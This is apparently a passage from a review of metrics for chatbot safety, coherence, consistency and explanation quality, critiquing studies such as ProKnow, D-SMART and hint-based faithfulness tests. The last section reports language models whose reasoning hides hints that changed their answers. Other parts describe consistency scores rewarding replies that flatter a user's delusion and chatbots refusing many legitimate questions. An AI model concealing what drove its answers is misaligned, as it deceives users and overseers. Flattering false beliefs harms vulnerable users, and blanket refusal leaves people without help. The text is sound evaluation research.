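The safety metric is the average number of "unsafe matches" per question, and lower is better. Confusingly, an unsafe match is a name, word or phrase in the question that does not match anything in the lexicon, even partially. "Did you check your dopamine?" scores at least 1 because "dopamine" is not in the lexicon. The published averages are so low that the program must ignore ordinary words such as "do" and "you".

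The average number of knowledge context matches is meant to measure explainability. The program breaks a question into subject, verb and object, turns these into vectors, and measures how close they are to clinical concepts, on a scale from 1 to 3. Roy and colleagues reason that clinicians learn more from a patient's answer when the question uses clinical terms. They prefer "Do you feel anxious or nervous?" to "Do you feel afraid of something?" because the first is closer to the GAD-7. Clinical wording may make the answer more useful, but that is very different from user-level explainability. The score does not depend on whether the program can tell a patient why it asked a question, and a different kind of test is needed to find out whether such a reason helps anyone.

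The average square rank error measures order:

rank error = sum of (rank − position)² / number of questions

If the program asks four questions in the order 2, 1, 3, 4, the error is (1 + 1 + 0 + 0) / 4, or 0.5. The ranks come from a classifier trained on the psychiatrists' order.

The paper also gives formulas for the first two metrics, but they cannot have produced the published results, which fit the verbal definitions better. The formula for unsafe matches subtracts at most 1 from the number of distinct terms in the question and the lexicon combined. Even with only the 25 lexicon entries in the excerpt, every question would score at least 24, yet the highest published average is 2.5. The formula for knowledge matches gives a proportion, which can't exceed 1, but the published scores run from 1.0 to 1.522.

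### Where "89% safer" comes from

Roy and colleagues tested four language models, each with and without their algorithm. Two were existing designs (a standard transformer and T5), and they built the other two, QG-LSTM and QG-T.

| Model | Unsafe matches | Fall | Knowledge matches | Rank error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2.2 → 0.306 | 86% | 1.0 → 1.522 | 0.0134 → 0.0001 |
| T5 | 2.0 → 0.171 | 91% | 1.0 → 1.412 | 0.0080 → 0.0001 |
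| QG-LSTM | 1.167 → 0.106 | 91% | 1.0 → 1.123 | 0.0070 → 0.0005 |
| QG-T | 1.32 → 0.133 | 90% | 1.0 → 1.273 | 0.0060 → 0.0007 |

Unsafe matches fell by 89.6% on average, which is evidently the source of the headline figure. "89% safer" therefore means the questions contained 89% fewer terms from outside the lexicon. Sarkar and colleagues later cited the result as "an 85% improvement in safety". Someone who read only that sentence could easily think the study had counted harmful questions.

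The paper also uses the figure 82% for two different quantities. In the abstract it is the average improvement over ordinary language models, and in the results it is the share of questions that were safe, explainable and in line with clinical guidelines. Roy and colleagues do not describe how they judged individual questions to get that share. They call the other 18% "negative outcomes", and their examples are questions with the wrong rank, such as "Do you feel nervous?" ranked second when it should come first.

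Mistakes in 18% of cases are hard to reconcile with the tiny rank errors in the table. Swapping two neighbouring questions in a list of four gives an error of 0.5, so the transformer's average of 0.0134 without the algorithm is equivalent to one such swap in about 37 lists, which leaves little room for improvement. With the algorithm, the equivalent is one swap in about 4,600 lists. The classifier may partly explain the discrepancy, since a misplaced question can still count as correct if the classifier gives it the wrong rank.

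The explainability results are weaker. The rise in knowledge matches was statistically significant for the transformer and T5, but not for the two models that Roy and colleagues designed. They caution that a higher score does not always mean a better model, because adding one meaningful concept can raise the score. "Do you feel anxious, panicky and on edge?" might well score higher than "Do you feel anxious?", but a patient who answers "yes" could mean any of the three.

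### Choosing and grading with the same list

A further experiment shows what drives the improvement. Roy and colleagues added the parts of the algorithm one at a time and measured the results after each step. These are the figures for T5, along with ROUGE-L, which measures shared wording with reference questions:

| Scores used to choose questions | ROUGE-L | Unsafe matches | Knowledge matches | Rank error |
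|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model only | 0.71 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.0001 |
| + tag and rank | 0.77 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.0001 |
| + knowledge base | 0.77 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 0.0001 |
| + safety lexicon | 0.77 | 0.2 | 1.3 | 0.0001 |

Unsafe matches stay at 2.5 until the lexicon helps choose the questions, then drop to 0.2. They follow the same pattern in the other two models, falling from 1.6 to 0.1 and from 1.32 to 0.133 at the last step. Similarly, knowledge matches rise only when the program starts using the knowledge base.

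Treating this drop as evidence of safety is circular, because the program favors questions with words from the list and the metric checks for those same words. The drop shows that the algorithm works as intended, but it would have looked much the same if the list had been a poor guide to safety.

ROUGE-L, the closest measure to an outside check, does not change when the lexicon is added, and neither does BLEU. By these measures, a twelvefold drop in "unsafe" terms brought the questions no closer to the reference questions. This is odd, because replacing about two terms per question should change how much wording they share with the references. The baselines also differ between the two experiments. T5 without the algorithm has a rank error of 0.008 in the main results and 0.0001 here, where the algorithm does not improve its ordering. Roy and colleagues do not explain the difference, so the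 exact size of any of these gains is uncertain.

Machine translation researchers call the same problem "metric interference". In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 20 candidate translations of each sentence and used COMET, a neural-network metric, to select one. Compared with the model's ordinary output, selection raised the average COMET score for English to Chinese from 87.22 to 88.38 but lowered BLEU from 44.46 to 40.21. Comparisons with human ratings showed that selection had inflated the COMET scores.

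A higher score can still reflect real improvement after developers have optimised for the metric. When Pombal and colleagues used metrics to filter training data instead of selecting translations, most of the other metrics improved too. The distortion was worse when they used a metric to select the output directly, as ProKnow does with its lexicon.

One remedy is to use different metrics for selecting outputs and evaluating them. *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) used one metric only to select translations, then evaluated the results with five others and, for English to Japanese, with human ratings. But Pombal and colleagues found that selection also inflated the scores of metrics correlated with the selection metric, so switching metrics is not always enough. ProKnow's knowledge base and lexicon both draw on the PHQ-9 and GAD-7, so neither can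 provide much independent support for the other. Ratings from psychiatrists who had not seen the scores would be far more convincing.

### What the word list catches and what it misses

The lexicon does keep questions close to vocabulary that clinicians have approved. When a patient reported little interest or pleasure in doing things, QG-T's candidates without the algorithm included "Did you check your dopamine?" and "Do you feel your brain is affected?" With the algorithm, they included a plainly better question about how long the patient had been struggling with this loss of interest. A word list is also easy to inspect, so a developer can see why the program marked a question down. The lexicon could be a useful filter for a tool that is only supposed to paraphrase a questionnaire.

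But this method counts words as unsafe if they are not on the list. Without the algorithm, QG-T's third candidate was "Did you intend to indulge in risky behaviors?", which Roy and colleagues say counted as less safe because "risky behaviors" is not in the lexicon. The wording is clumsy, but a clinician may well need to know whether a depressed patient is taking risks.

The printed excerpt is enough to construct a worse case. Consider two questions for a patient with depression:

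- "Do you feel hopelessness because you have nothing to live for?"
- "Have you thought about hurting yourself?"

The first question is cruel because it assumes that the patient has nothing to live for. It has no unsafe matches, though, because "hopelessness" and "nothing to live for" are both on the list. The second is close to a question that the PHQ-9 requires, but it has at least one unsafe match because "hurting yourself" is not in the excerpt.

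The full lexicon may include self-harm, since its developers worked from the PHQ-9. That would correct the second question's score but not the first's, because adding entries can only lower a question's count. Deleting "nothing to live for" from the lexicon would make the metric flag the cruel question, but also any gentle one that used the phrase. The harm comes from how the words are combined, and the metric only checks whether they are in the lexicon.

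Like ISEEQ's coherence score, the metric does not account for questions that the program never asks, and the paper's own demonstration includes a serious example. A user writes of feeling "really low", crying without warning and being unable to get out of bed. The program identifies four PHQ-9 items that the post does not answer: restlessness or slowness, appetite, concentration, and thoughts of self-harm or of being better off dead. It then produces three questions, headed "Model generated safe questions", which cover restlessness, diet and concentration but not self-harm.

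This is a single example, and the program might have raised the subject later. The chatbot that uses ProKnow also has a separate safeguard. *Demo Alleviate* (Roy, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2023), a paper by its developers, describes how the chatbot compares the conversation with questionnaires on alarming behaviour and alerts emergency services if it detects possible suicidal thoughts. But this relies on the user bringing up such thoughts, and many people will not mention them unless asked.

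### No ratings from clinicians

Roy and colleagues acknowledge that reading their safety metric as a measure of harm "would require expert validation". One of their research questions is whether the knowledge base improves explanations "as judged qualitatively by clinicians", but they report no clinician ratings of the generated questions, and neither does the Alleviate paper. The psychiatrists helped prepare the data, the lexicon and the metrics, so the scores have some content evidence, but they have no criterion evidence.

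With little more work, the psychiatrists, who had already gone through two sets of 640 questions, could have rated a few hundred generated ones without knowing which came from ProKnow. Roy and colleagues could then have checked whether questions with more unsafe matches got worse ratings. In *Building Trust in Mental Health Chatbots*, experts similarly rated GPT-3.5's answers on a scale from 1 to 10.

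Other attempts to judge clinical text by its wording give little reason to assume that the ratings would have agreed. *Beyond Simulations* (2026), a study of 20,000 real conversations about mental health, warns against judging a reply's safety only by whether it contains the text of a crisis hotline message. A chatbot could pass such a test by pasting in the message and ignoring what the user wrote. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) goes further and argues that, in mental health, the metrics that are easiest to compute are the least informative about clinical risk. It also cites a review in which 50% of studies of rule-based chatbots tested clinical efficacy, compared with 16% of studies of chatbots built on language models.

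*ClinicalBench* (2026) compared a keyword-based scorer with physicians' judgements of the same answers in a related task, answering questions about hospital records. Across the 240 reported judgements, the scorer and the physicians agreed about 54% of the time, ranging from 35% on family history to 70% on negation (for example, whether a record rules out a condition). The scorer usually erred by rejecting answers that the physicians accepted, which wastes good answers but does not endanger anyone.

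The exception was questions about change in a patient's condition, where the scorer was too lenient on 8 of 30 answers, compared with 5 of the other 210. Physicians also had safety concerns about 83.9% of the items in this category, more than in any other, so the scorer let through the most bad answers where safety was the greatest concern. ProKnow uses a different scorer, so these percentages would not transfer to it. But an overall agreement rate would have hidden this pattern, and it is impossible to tell from Roy and colleagues' data whether their lexicon has a similar weakness.

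## Entailment and consistency scores in open conversation

ISEEQ and ProKnow scored questions against material that people had prepared in advance. Open conversation rarely offers such material, because users may raise any subject and many replies would be acceptable. Researchers have therefore compared each reply with the preceding conversation, assuming that a good reply follows from what came before. Others ask a chatbot the same question many times and check whether its answers agree. Both kinds of score are called "consistency", and a chatbot can do well on either while giving dangerous advice.

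### Replies that follow from the conversation

*Evaluating Coherence in Dialogue Systems using Entailment* (Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2019) uses the conversation so far as the premise and the chatbot's reply as the hypothesis. In its example of a failure, a chatbot mentions its three cats, then says it has none when the user asks how many it has. An entailment model should label this reply a contradiction.

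Most good replies are harder to classify. "I had pasta" is a sensible answer to "What did you eat?", but it does not follow logically from the question. Dziri and colleagues avoided this problem by redefining the labels. They built 1.1 million training pairs from conversations between people playing assigned characters. They labelled the real next utterance as entailment, and labelled random utterances from other conversations and stock replies such as "I don't know" as neutral. For contradictions, they used strings of random words from the conversation and some contradictory pairs from a standard dataset. "Entailment" in their metric therefore means something like "resembles what a person would say next".

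To test the metric, five native English speakers rated chatbot replies on a four-point scale in 150 dialogues from Reddit and 150 from film subtitles. The better of two entailment models matched the majority rating 55.3% of the time on Reddit and 49.8% on the subtitles. These results are hard to interpret because Dziri and colleagues do not explain how they matched four ratings to three labels, and they refer readers to an earlier paper for the questions raters were asked. Random guessing among three labels would be right a third of the time, and always choosing the most common label might do much better.

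People tended to give higher ratings to replies that the model labelled entailment. But they rated neutral replies lower than contradictions, apparently because the neutral ones were often off topic. A much simpler measure, the distance in meaning between the reply and the previous utterance, had a correlation of −0.404 with the ratings on the subtitles and −0.287 on Reddit (negative because a more distant reply should get a lower rating). Dziri and colleagues don't report a correlation for the entailment models, so we can't tell from their results whether entailment improves on similarity. Their conclusion that such metrics can substitute for human judgement is too strong for these figures, even for ordinary chat.

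### Learning from damaged dialogues

Ghazarian, Wen and colleagues (2022) score a whole conversation at once in *DEAM*. They treat conversations between people as coherent, damage copies of them, and train a classifier to tell the two apart. The coherence score is the classifier's probability that a conversation is undamaged.

Earlier metrics of this type shuffled the utterances or inserted random ones. Ghazarian and colleagues considered this too crude because advanced chatbots rarely make such obvious mistakes. DEAM instead converts the text into a graph of its meaning, alters the graph, and turns it back into sentences. The alterations can make a speaker contradict an earlier statement, make a pronoun refer to the wrong thing, replace a word with one from elsewhere in the conversation that doesn't fit, or remove questions and details.

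The main test used 125 conversations, some between two people and some between a person and a chatbot. Five people had rated each one for coherence from 0 to 2. DEAM's scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.47 with these ratings, while the same classifier trained on the older kinds of damage had correlations of 0.29 to 0.32. On a larger set of 2,200 conversations, which people had rated from 1 to 3, DEAM's correlation was only 0.19. Training on more realistic damage helps, but a developer who relied on DEAM to find the least coherent conversations in the larger set would miss many of them.

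The raters also judged the overall quality of each conversation. On the smaller set, DEAM correlated more strongly with these ratings (0.55) than with the coherence ratings. The difference could be due to chance with so few conversations, but good discriminant evidence would show a stronger correlation with coherence. One possible reason is that removing questions and details makes a conversation duller without making it less logical. When Ghazarian and colleagues left out this kind of damage, the correlation with overall quality fell to 0.35. However, leaving out the ill-fitting words had the same effect, so dullness cannot be the whole explanation.

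A classifier trained this way learns to recognise the faults its developers put in, and harmful advice is not among DEAM's four. The classifier could even mark down a safe reply, because a conversation in which a chatbot declines to explain how much of a medicine would be fatal may resemble one from which DEAM has deleted details. Ghazarian and colleagues also looked through 50 poor conversations and found a common fault they had not covered, which was replies that make no sense. They left it for later because reproducing it would mostly require outside knowledge, which is also needed to recognise bad medical advice.

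### D-SMART and the user's false beliefs

D-SMART is an add-on for language models that stores the facts stated in a conversation and searches them before replying. Lei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *D-SMART*, wanted a new way to measure its effect because they had found that a GPT-4 judge could give high marks to a fluent reply that contradicted something earlier. Their consistency score uses two of the entailment model's three probabilities:

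consistency = ((P entailment − P contradiction) + 1) / 2

A reply classified with certainty scores 1 for entailment, 0.5 for neutral and 0 for contradiction. Lei and colleagues also report the share of replies labeled as entailment.

On MT-Bench-101, a collection of conversations covering 13 tasks, adding D-SMART to GPT-4o raised the average consistency score from 0.594 to 0.692 and the share of replies labelled entailment from 20.9% to 38.5%. Even with D-SMART, most replies were not entailed by the conversation. This is not a concern, because a useful reply usually adds something new. A chatbot that merely repeated its user's words would have an entailment rate close to 100%.

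Suppose a user writes, "My neighbours are sending me messages through the television." One chatbot builds on this belief and replies, "They chose the television so that only you would notice." Another questions it and replies, "I don't think your neighbours can do that, but it sounds frightening. Is there someone you could talk to today?" The scores below are based on invented but plausible probabilities.

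| Reply | P entailment | P contradiction | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builds on the belief | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.875 |
| Questions the belief | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.175 |

The dangerous reply scores five times as high as the careful one. Training a chatbot to raise this score could produce the same flattery as training it to please users.

The example depends on the score taking the user's messages into account. Lei and colleagues write only that they compare each reply with "the dialogue history". But they also report scores for the first reply in a conversation, when the only history is the user's message, so the history seems to include user messages.

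Leaving them out would help only partly. The careful reply would no longer lose marks for disagreeing with the user, but if the chatbot had already gone along with the belief for several turns, questioning it would contradict the chatbot's earlier replies. The score would penalise the chatbot for correcting itself. In two of the tasks in MT-Bench-101, the best reply has to contradict something in the conversation. One tests whether a model corrects a mistake that the user has pointed out, and the other tests whether it sticks to a right answer when the user wrongly disputes it.

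D-SMART's memory could make matters worse. It draws only on the conversation, and when new information conflicts with a stored fact, the program deletes the older one. This works well when a user corrects a date, but if a user first reports a prescription for one tablet a day and later insists that the dose is five, the program may store five as the correct dose. Lei and colleagues leave the use of outside knowledge to future work.

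The consistency score was not compared with human ratings, so the main evidence for it is a few worked examples. In one, a user asked how many of ten girls had met a target for sit-ups. GPT-4o answered six, although the correct count from the figures in the conversation was eight. The reply's low consistency score, 0.34, reflected the error, but the GPT-4 judge also rated the reply poorly, at 2 out of 10.

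Another example is less convincing. A system first named developers among the people who should deal with the risks of AI, and later wrote that AI can reflect its developers' biases. The entailment model labelled the later reply a contradiction, but both statements can be true. If contradiction is the most probable label, the formula must give a score below 0.5, but this reply scored 0.57 and another reply labelled a contradiction scored 0.63. Lei and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy.

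Consistency and quality can move in opposite directions. Giving the small model Qwen3-8B D-SMART's memory without the procedure for searching it raised its consistency score from 0.66 to 0.70 but lowered the GPT-4 judge's rating of its replies from 7.80 to 5.69.

### Asking a language model about coherence

*Dialogue-SWEBench* (King and Flanigan, 2026) uses a language-model judge, Google's Gemma 4, to rate conversations in which coding agents fix software for a simulated user. The judge checks whether each of the agent's messages follows from the conversation without repeating it, and whether the messages together move towards solving the user's problem. A conversation scores 3 if it meets both criteria, 2 if it meets only one, and 1 if it meets neither.

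Human annotators rated 360 conversations, 30 from each of 12 systems, on the same scale. They agreed moderately with the judge, with a kappa of 0.51 when a two-point disagreement counts four times as much as a one-point disagreement. The judge was better at comparing systems. It correctly ordered 84.3% of the 51 pairs whose human ratings differed significantly. That figure leaves out the closest pairs, which are the hardest to rank.

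This is stronger evidence than Lei and colleagues offer for their score, because people and the judge answered the same question about the same conversations. It supports using the judge to compare coding agents, with less confidence about any single conversation. It does not apply to safety, because the definition of coherence accepts any goal the user has. That rarely matters when the goal is to repair software. But if a user wanted help with a dangerously strict diet, the most "coherent" chatbot would be the one that asked good questions and then planned the diet well.

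### Quality and safety as separate tasks

The organisers of DSTC12, a 2025 competition for programs that evaluate chatbots, set separate tasks for quality and safety. Mendonça, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe the results in *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track*. Eleven teams registered but only three took part, and the rules limited them to open models with fewer than 13 billion parameters, so the results are limited evidence of how well the strongest models evaluate chatbots.

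For the quality task, six undergraduates held 120 conversations with six chatbots and rated each conversation on ten qualities, including empathy, trustworthiness, relevance and overall quality. The best program was the organisers' own baseline, a small Llama model with a simple prompt, which had an average correlation of 0.168 with the students' ratings. This average is inflated because the organisers ignored minus signs when calculating it, in case a team had reversed a scale. The baseline's correlation with the skill ratings was negative, so ignoring the sign raised its average. With the signs restored, the average is about 0.12.

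The programs' scores correlated better with the students' overall impressions, at 0.31 to 0.38. Correlations with trustworthiness, perhaps the closest of the ten to safety, ranged from −0.11 to 0.24. All the programs also scored Mistral's chatbot higher, although the students had ranked it significantly lower, so they could mislead even a developer who only wanted to choose between chatbots.

The safety task asked programs to detect replies in seven hazard categories, such as violent crime, hate, and suicide or self-harm. The organisers measured the chance that a program would give a random unsafe reply a higher risk score than a random safe one, so guessing would score 0.5. On conversations translated from English into seven other languages, the best program scored 0.965. On replies that might break the laws or customs of a particular place, no program scored above 0.513. GPT-4o labelled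 these replies and a single annotator checked the labels, so labelling errors may explain some of the failure. Still, a developer who saw only the first result would badly overestimate how well the program works across cultures.

Because the two tasks used different conversations, the competition can't show whether the quality scores would have predicted the safety labels. *DialogBench* (Ou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) gives a rough indication that they might not. It tested 26 language models with separate multiple-choice questions on coherence, consistency, correctness and safety. Two of the models, Baichuan2-13B-Chat and InternLM-Chat-7B, scored almost the same at picking the right next turn in an English conversation (76.1% and 77.1%), but scored 42.7% and 64.4% at recognising offensive language. Recognising offensive language is different from avoiding it, but a developer could not have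 predicted this gap from the models' coherence scores.

### Coherence relations in a safety assistant

The best case for a link between coherence and safety comes from research that defines coherence differently. Linguists call a text coherent when its parts are related in recognisable ways, such as by cause, condition, correction or contrast. By this definition, even a reply that corrects a user's false belief is coherent.

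*Coherence-Driven Multimodal Safety Dialogue with Active Learning for Embodied Agents* (Hassan, Chung and colleagues, 2025) applied these relations to a household robot that warns people about hazards, such as a knife at the edge of a table. GPT-4o identified the relations in a description of each hazard, chose a suitable relation for the robot's next reply, and wrote an example. The researchers then trained a smaller model, Mistral 7B, on 200 of these cases. In the full system, M-CoDAL, a program also selected the cases the model handled worst.

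| Version of Mistral 7B | Safety score | Average reply length |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 79.95 | 254 |
| Random cases, no coherence relations | 79.35 | 176 |
| Random cases with coherence relations | 80.90 | 231 |
| Selected cases with coherence relations (M-CoDAL) | 82.03 | 275 |

The fairest comparison is between the two versions trained on random cases, where the one with coherence relations scored 1.55 points higher. The full method also raised the safety scores of two other models, Llama 3 by 2.35 points and a very small version of Qwen by 3.73. Improvements in three models are a reason to take the idea seriously.

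The safety score is a problem because it came from another copy of Mistral 7B. Hassan and colleagues used this model because standard safety classifiers had missed the nuances of these conversations, but they don't report checking its scores against human ratings. A copy of Mistral also rated safety when the program selected the training cases, so the last row of the table has a milder form of ProKnow's problem of using the same tool to choose and grade. The comparison between random cases avoids this, but its gain is small and is reported without a confidence interval.

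The scorer may also have favoured long replies. Across the nine systems that Hassan and colleagues tested, safety scores correlated with average reply length (about 0.66). The tiny Qwen model wrote the longest replies and had the highest safety score (83.15), while GPT-4o had the lowest (78.65). Nine systems are too few to show this conclusively. A better test would be to have people rate pairs of replies of similar length.

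Hassan and colleagues also had eight people act out staged hazards with a robot and rate how persuasive its warnings were. M-CoDAL's warnings averaged 3.88 on a five-point scale, against 2.06 for a robot running GPT-4o. Persuasiveness isn't a direct measure of safety, and the two robots differed in much more than coherence training. The interviews suggest that M-CoDAL's persistence made the difference. When one participant promised to deal with a hazard later, M-CoDAL persisted, whereas the GPT-4o robot "just agreed and left". The robot that agreed could easily have received the higher score on a measure like D-SMART's.

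### The same answer every time

The other meaning of consistency is getting the same answer when a question is repeated or rephrased. SelfCheckGPT, a method from 2023, has a language model answer a prompt several times and checks whether the other answers support each sentence of the original. If they do not, the model may have made that sentence up. Semantic entropy, which Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at the University of Oxford published in 2024, sorts the answers into groups with the same meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, a more natural job for an entailment model than deciding whether a reply follows from a question. The method then measures how widely the answers are spread:

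entropy = −sum of p × log₂(p)

Here p is the share of answers in each group. Suppose a user asks ten times whether two medicines are safe to take together. If the chatbot says "yes" five times and "no" five times, the entropy is 1, and some of the answers must be wrong. If it says "yes" all ten times, the entropy is 0 whether or not the combination is dangerous. Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to detect answers that a model makes up arbitrarily, and they acknowledged that it does not address systematic errors.

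Studies of suicide risk contain several examples of systematic error. The review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* describes a study in which GPT-4o recommended hospitalization for every veteran in a set of cases, regardless of how acute the risk was. The recommendations were perfectly consistent, but they did not help identify which veterans needed hospital care.

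In the 2025 study *Competency of Large Language Models in Evaluating Appropriate Responses to Suicidal Ideation*, Ryan McBain of the research organisation RAND and colleagues had ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini rate possible replies to people with suicidal thoughts. All three rated the replies as more appropriate than expert suicidologists did, by between 0.61 and 0.86 points on average, according to the review *Effectiveness of Chatbots in Mental Health Screening and Assessment*. Repeating the test would not remove this leniency, and comparing the models with one another would not reveal it, because all three err in the same direction.

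In the other study, McBain's team put 30 questions about suicide to the same three companies' chatbots, 100 times each, and recorded how often they answered directly. Clinicians had already rated the risk of each question, according to Euronews (2025) by how likely it was that an answer could help someone act on suicidal thoughts. They did not rate the 9,000 answers, so the study measured whether chatbots answered directly less often as the risk rose, but could not establish whether a direct answer was accurate or a refusal was kind.

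The chatbots' behavior broadly matched the clinicians' risk ratings only at the extremes. ChatGPT and Claude always answered very-low-risk questions directly, and ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini never directly answered very-high-risk ones. HealthDay's *Chatbots do well responding to low and high risk suicide questions* reports that the odds of a direct answer to a low-, medium- or high-risk question did not differ significantly from the odds for a very-low-risk one. This evidence is weaker than the total of 9,000 answers might suggest, because the same questions were repeated and each risk level had only a handful. Compared with ChatGPT, the odds of a direct answer were about twice as high for Claude and about 90% lower for Gemini.

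*Beyond Simulations* repeated the test in 2026 with newer models and with Ash, a chatbot built for mental-health support. The table gives the average share of direct answers.

| Chatbot | All 30 questions | High risk (5 questions) | Very high risk (6 questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.4% | 33.6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 67.7% | 78.8% | 13.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.2% | 56.2% | 0.2% |
| Ash | 11.3% | 0% | – |

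Almost all of GPT-5.1's direct answers in the last column came from one question, which it answered directly 81% of the time. No one would have predicted this from McBain's earlier results or from those for GPT-5, so *Beyond Simulations* is a good argument for repeating safety tests whenever a model changes. A chatbot that refused almost everything would also get low figures like Ash's, so those figures may not mean that Ash is safer. Ash never answered 20 of the 30 questions directly, including some that clinicians placed outside the two highest risk categories. A person who wants information about suicide prevention may be worse off without a direct answer.

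A consistency score would be a poor measure of safety for these results. If p is the share of direct answers, the chance that two runs agree on whether to answer directly is p² + (1 − p)². This is about 0.69 for the question that GPT-5.1 answered directly 81% of the time. GPT-5.1 could raise its score to 1 either by always refusing the question or by always giving the dangerous answer.

Inconsistency is still worth measuring because it shows that a single test can't be trusted. An evaluator who asked GPT-5.1 that question once would have a 19% chance of seeing a safe refusal and passing the model, but a user who asked it in two separate conversations would have about a 96% chance of getting at least one direct answer. Even if a chatbot gives a dangerous answer only 1% of the time, someone who tries ten times has nearly a 10% chance of getting one.

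Repeating a question 100 times in the same words does not show how a chatbot responds when users rephrase it, as many will after a refusal. Researchers can test this by writing several versions of each question, but whether the answers should match depends on what changes between versions. A chatbot should give the same warning about an overdose whether the user writes "paracetamol" or "acetaminophen", two names for the same drug. But it should respond differently to a parent asking about the maximum dose for a child's fever than to someone who asks about the maximum dose after writing that they want to die. A score that rewarded matching answers would penalise the chatbot for recognising that the second user is at risk.

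## Scores for explanations and what people learn from them

Users may be unable to check a chatbot's answer even if it gives the same one every time. If the chatbot gives reasons, developers need a way to judge them. They can score an explanation automatically by comparing it with one that a person wrote, testing whether it mentions something known to have affected the answer, or having a language model rate how convincing it sounds. Few studies also test whether readers understand the system better or make better decisions.

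### Similarity to a human-written explanation

The oldest approach treats an explanation like a translation and measures how closely it resembles a reference. Clinciu, Eshghi and Hastie (2021), in *A Study of Automatic Metrics for the Evaluation of Natural Language Explanations*, tested it on explanations of three Bayesian networks, diagrams in which arrows show how some events affect the probability of others. In one, a burglary or an earthquake could set off an alarm. A group of 85 people wrote explanations, and 56 others rated a selection of them from 1 to 7 for informativeness and clarity. The researchers used top-rated explanations as references and correlated each metric's scores with the ratings:

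| Metric | Informativeness | Clarity |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 (single words) | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| BLEU-4 (phrases of up to four words) | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| BERTScore | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| BLEURT | 0.39 | 0.34 |

The metrics that compare meanings did best, but even their correlations with human ratings are weak. The raters disagreed a lot, which explains only part of the weakness. Krippendorff's alpha for informativeness was 0.38, even after Clinciu and colleagues removed the explanations that split the raters most evenly. Combining three such ratings gives a reliability of about 0.65, so BLEURT's correlation would rise from 0.39 to only about 0.49 if the ratings were perfectly reliable.

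A single similarity score also doesn't show what is wrong with an explanation. "The grass is getting wet" scored 7 for clarity and 1.5 for informativeness, while a longer explanation that closely matched the reference scored 3 for clarity and 7 for informativeness. Because the raters could see the diagrams, the study avoided the main difficulty with chatbots, that nobody can see how they reach their answers. A chatbot's explanation can match the reference word for word even if the chatbot reached its answer in some other way.

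Later studies found much the same. For explanations of why a social media post is hateful, *Chain of Explanation* (2022) reports that BLEURT scores correlated at 0.50 with informativeness and 0.41 with clarity. *Explanation Regeneration via Information Bottleneck* (2022) found that BLEU and BERTScore matched human judgements of grammar well, but clearly differed from human judgements of whether an explanation was sufficient or concise. The human-written explanations used as references may also be poor. *Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2021), a survey, cites evidence that those in several standard datasets leave out information needed to justify the judgement they explain.

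Researchers still use these scores. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports BLEU and BERTScore results and notes that existing work takes similarity to human explanations as a sign of how plausible an explanation would seem to users. The correlations above only weakly support this assumption. Much of the newer research tests whether an explanation mentions a known cause of the answer, or helps someone predict the system's behaviour, instead of comparing it with a reference.

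### Planted hints

To test faithfulness, researchers need to know at least one thing that really affected the answer, so they plant it. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask again with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer A. If the model switches to A, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful account of its reasoning should say so:

faithfulness rate = switches where the reasoning acknowledges the hint / all switches to the hinted answer

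Anthropic ran the best-known version in 2025, using six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Unfaithful reasoning also tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so length is not a sign of faithfulness.

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models and found that they acknowledged the hints at rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. The models were least likely to acknowledge hints that came from their own earlier answer (35.5%) or from someone's stated opinion (53.9%). Both kinds of hint are common in conversation, where users often mention what they believe and chatbots can see their own earlier replies.

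A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only about 28.6% of their final answers. Young interprets this gap as suppression, but it could also arise because answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, someone who reads only the answer, as most users do, will usually not learn about the hint.

These percentages depend heavily on the method used to judge whether a model has acknowledged a hint. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 switches. A keyword search rated 74.4% of them faithful, the same search backed by a panel of language models rated 82.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4 rated 69.7%. The gap was widest for hints based on someone's opinion, where the panel method rated 97.3% faithful and Claude Sonnet 4 rated 53.9%. Agreement between these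 two methods was barely better than chance (kappa = 0.06).

Most of this disagreement is about what counts as an acknowledgement. Suppose a model writes, "The professor chose B, but let me work it out", and then argues for B. The response mentions the hint without stating that it influenced the answer. A keyword search would count this as faithful, but a judge looking for evidence that the answer depended on the hint might not. The choice of scoring method also affects how models rank. Qwen3.5-27B came first of the 12 by the panel method and seventh according to Claude Sonnet 4.

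*Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a post about a replication that used Redwood Research's automated research system, ran into the same problem. The replication could not reproduce Anthropic's figures for DeepSeek-R1. With Claude 3 Opus as the judge, the faithfulness rate was close to the published one, but the newer Claude Opus 4.8 rated the same transcripts as far more faithful. Nobody has established which judge is right.

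In the replication, all thirty models were more likely to acknowledge a hint when the hint was wrong, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. The gap was still 19 points after the authors removed questions that the models sometimes got right unaided. This is mildly reassuring for users, because the less faithful explanations more often came with correct answers. But the newest GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints relatively often and rarely acknowledged them. For many recent models, the judge could see only a summary of the reasoning, so these models' rates are not directly comparable with those of older models.

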